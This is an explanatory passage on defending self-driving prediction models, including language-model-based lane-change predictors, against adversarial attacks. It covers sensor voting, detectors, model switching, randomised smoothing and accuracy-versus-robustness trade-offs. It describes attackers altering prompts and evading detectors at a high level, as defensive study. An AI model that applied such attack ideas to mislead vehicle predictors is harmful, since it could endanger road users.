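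Redundant sensors help for a similar reason. If radar, camera and lidar report speeds of 85, 86 and 94 km/h, the car can use the middle value. An attacker who controls only one sensor can't push that value outside the range of the other two. This doesn't work for a distant car known only from a radio message, and heavy rain may affect several sensors at once.

Extra information can improve both accuracy and robustness. When Zhang and colleagues gave Trajectron++ a road map, its error fell by 22% on normal paths and by 31% under attack. The attacker in their study could choose how to drive but couldn't change the road layout.

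They also built a detector that flags a path when its acceleration varies too much. It caught 88% of attacked paths but also flagged 27% of normal ones. If one path in a hundred is an attack, only about 3% of its alarms are real, so a car that braked at every alarm would be unusable. Smoothing the flagged paths, a much milder response, reduced the error under attack by 12% but raised the normal error by 6%.

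A system could also use a detector to switch between two models, running the longer-trained lane-change model on ordinary prompts and the early-stopped one when the detector raises an alarm. With LoRA, both can share the original weights, so storing the second takes little extra space. If a detector for prompts had the same 88% and 27% rates, average recall would be 92.2% on clean prompts and 84.1% under attack. The combination would then have higher average recall than the longer-trained model at attack rates above 10%, compared with 26% for the early-stopped model alone. Nobody appears to have tried this on the lane-change task, and attackers who knew about the detector would look for changes that it misses.

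Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) warn in *TrajRS* that heuristic defences often fail against more sophisticated attacks. For pedestrian prediction, they instead adapt randomised smoothing, which combines a model's predictions for many randomly disturbed copies of an input. This method provides a guarantee against every change below a certain size, including those made by attacks not yet invented.

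### Rare attacks and severe ones

The case for keeping the more accurate lane-change model is strongest when attacks are rare and ordinary mistakes have serious consequences. For every 1,000 left changes on a motorway without attackers, the early-stopped model misses about 60 more than the longer-trained one. Those errors happen every day, and a developer can count them. The early-stopped model's extra robustness helps only against an attacker who may never appear, and whom a plausibility check might stop anyway.

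The case for robustness depends more on how bad an attack could be than on how often attacks happen. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a car driving straight ahead misled the predictor into expecting it to cut in. The self-driving car's planning rules then required braking at 12 m/s², harder than its software normally allows. After they retrained the predictor with their defences, the required braking fell to 6 m/s². A single event like this barely changes the average error, but it could kill someone in the car behind.

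Attacks can also hit many cars at once. Wang and Liu point out that manufacturers increasingly share the same language model between vehicles, so an attacker could practise on their own car and reuse what works. A weakness that can be exploited reliably also attracts more attackers, so a low attack rate before release may not last. A developer who expects this should weigh accuracy against robustness using the attack rate that would follow a successful attack.

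The chain-of-thought model mostly avoids this dilemma. Its average recall, like its F1, is higher than that of both other 13-billion-parameter models, at 95.3% on clean prompts and 90.0% under attack. The exception is again cars that change left, of which it recognises 70% under attack, compared with 75% for the longer-trained model without chain-of-thought. If attackers alter more than about 29% of prompts, the longer-trained model is the safer choice for spotting left changes.
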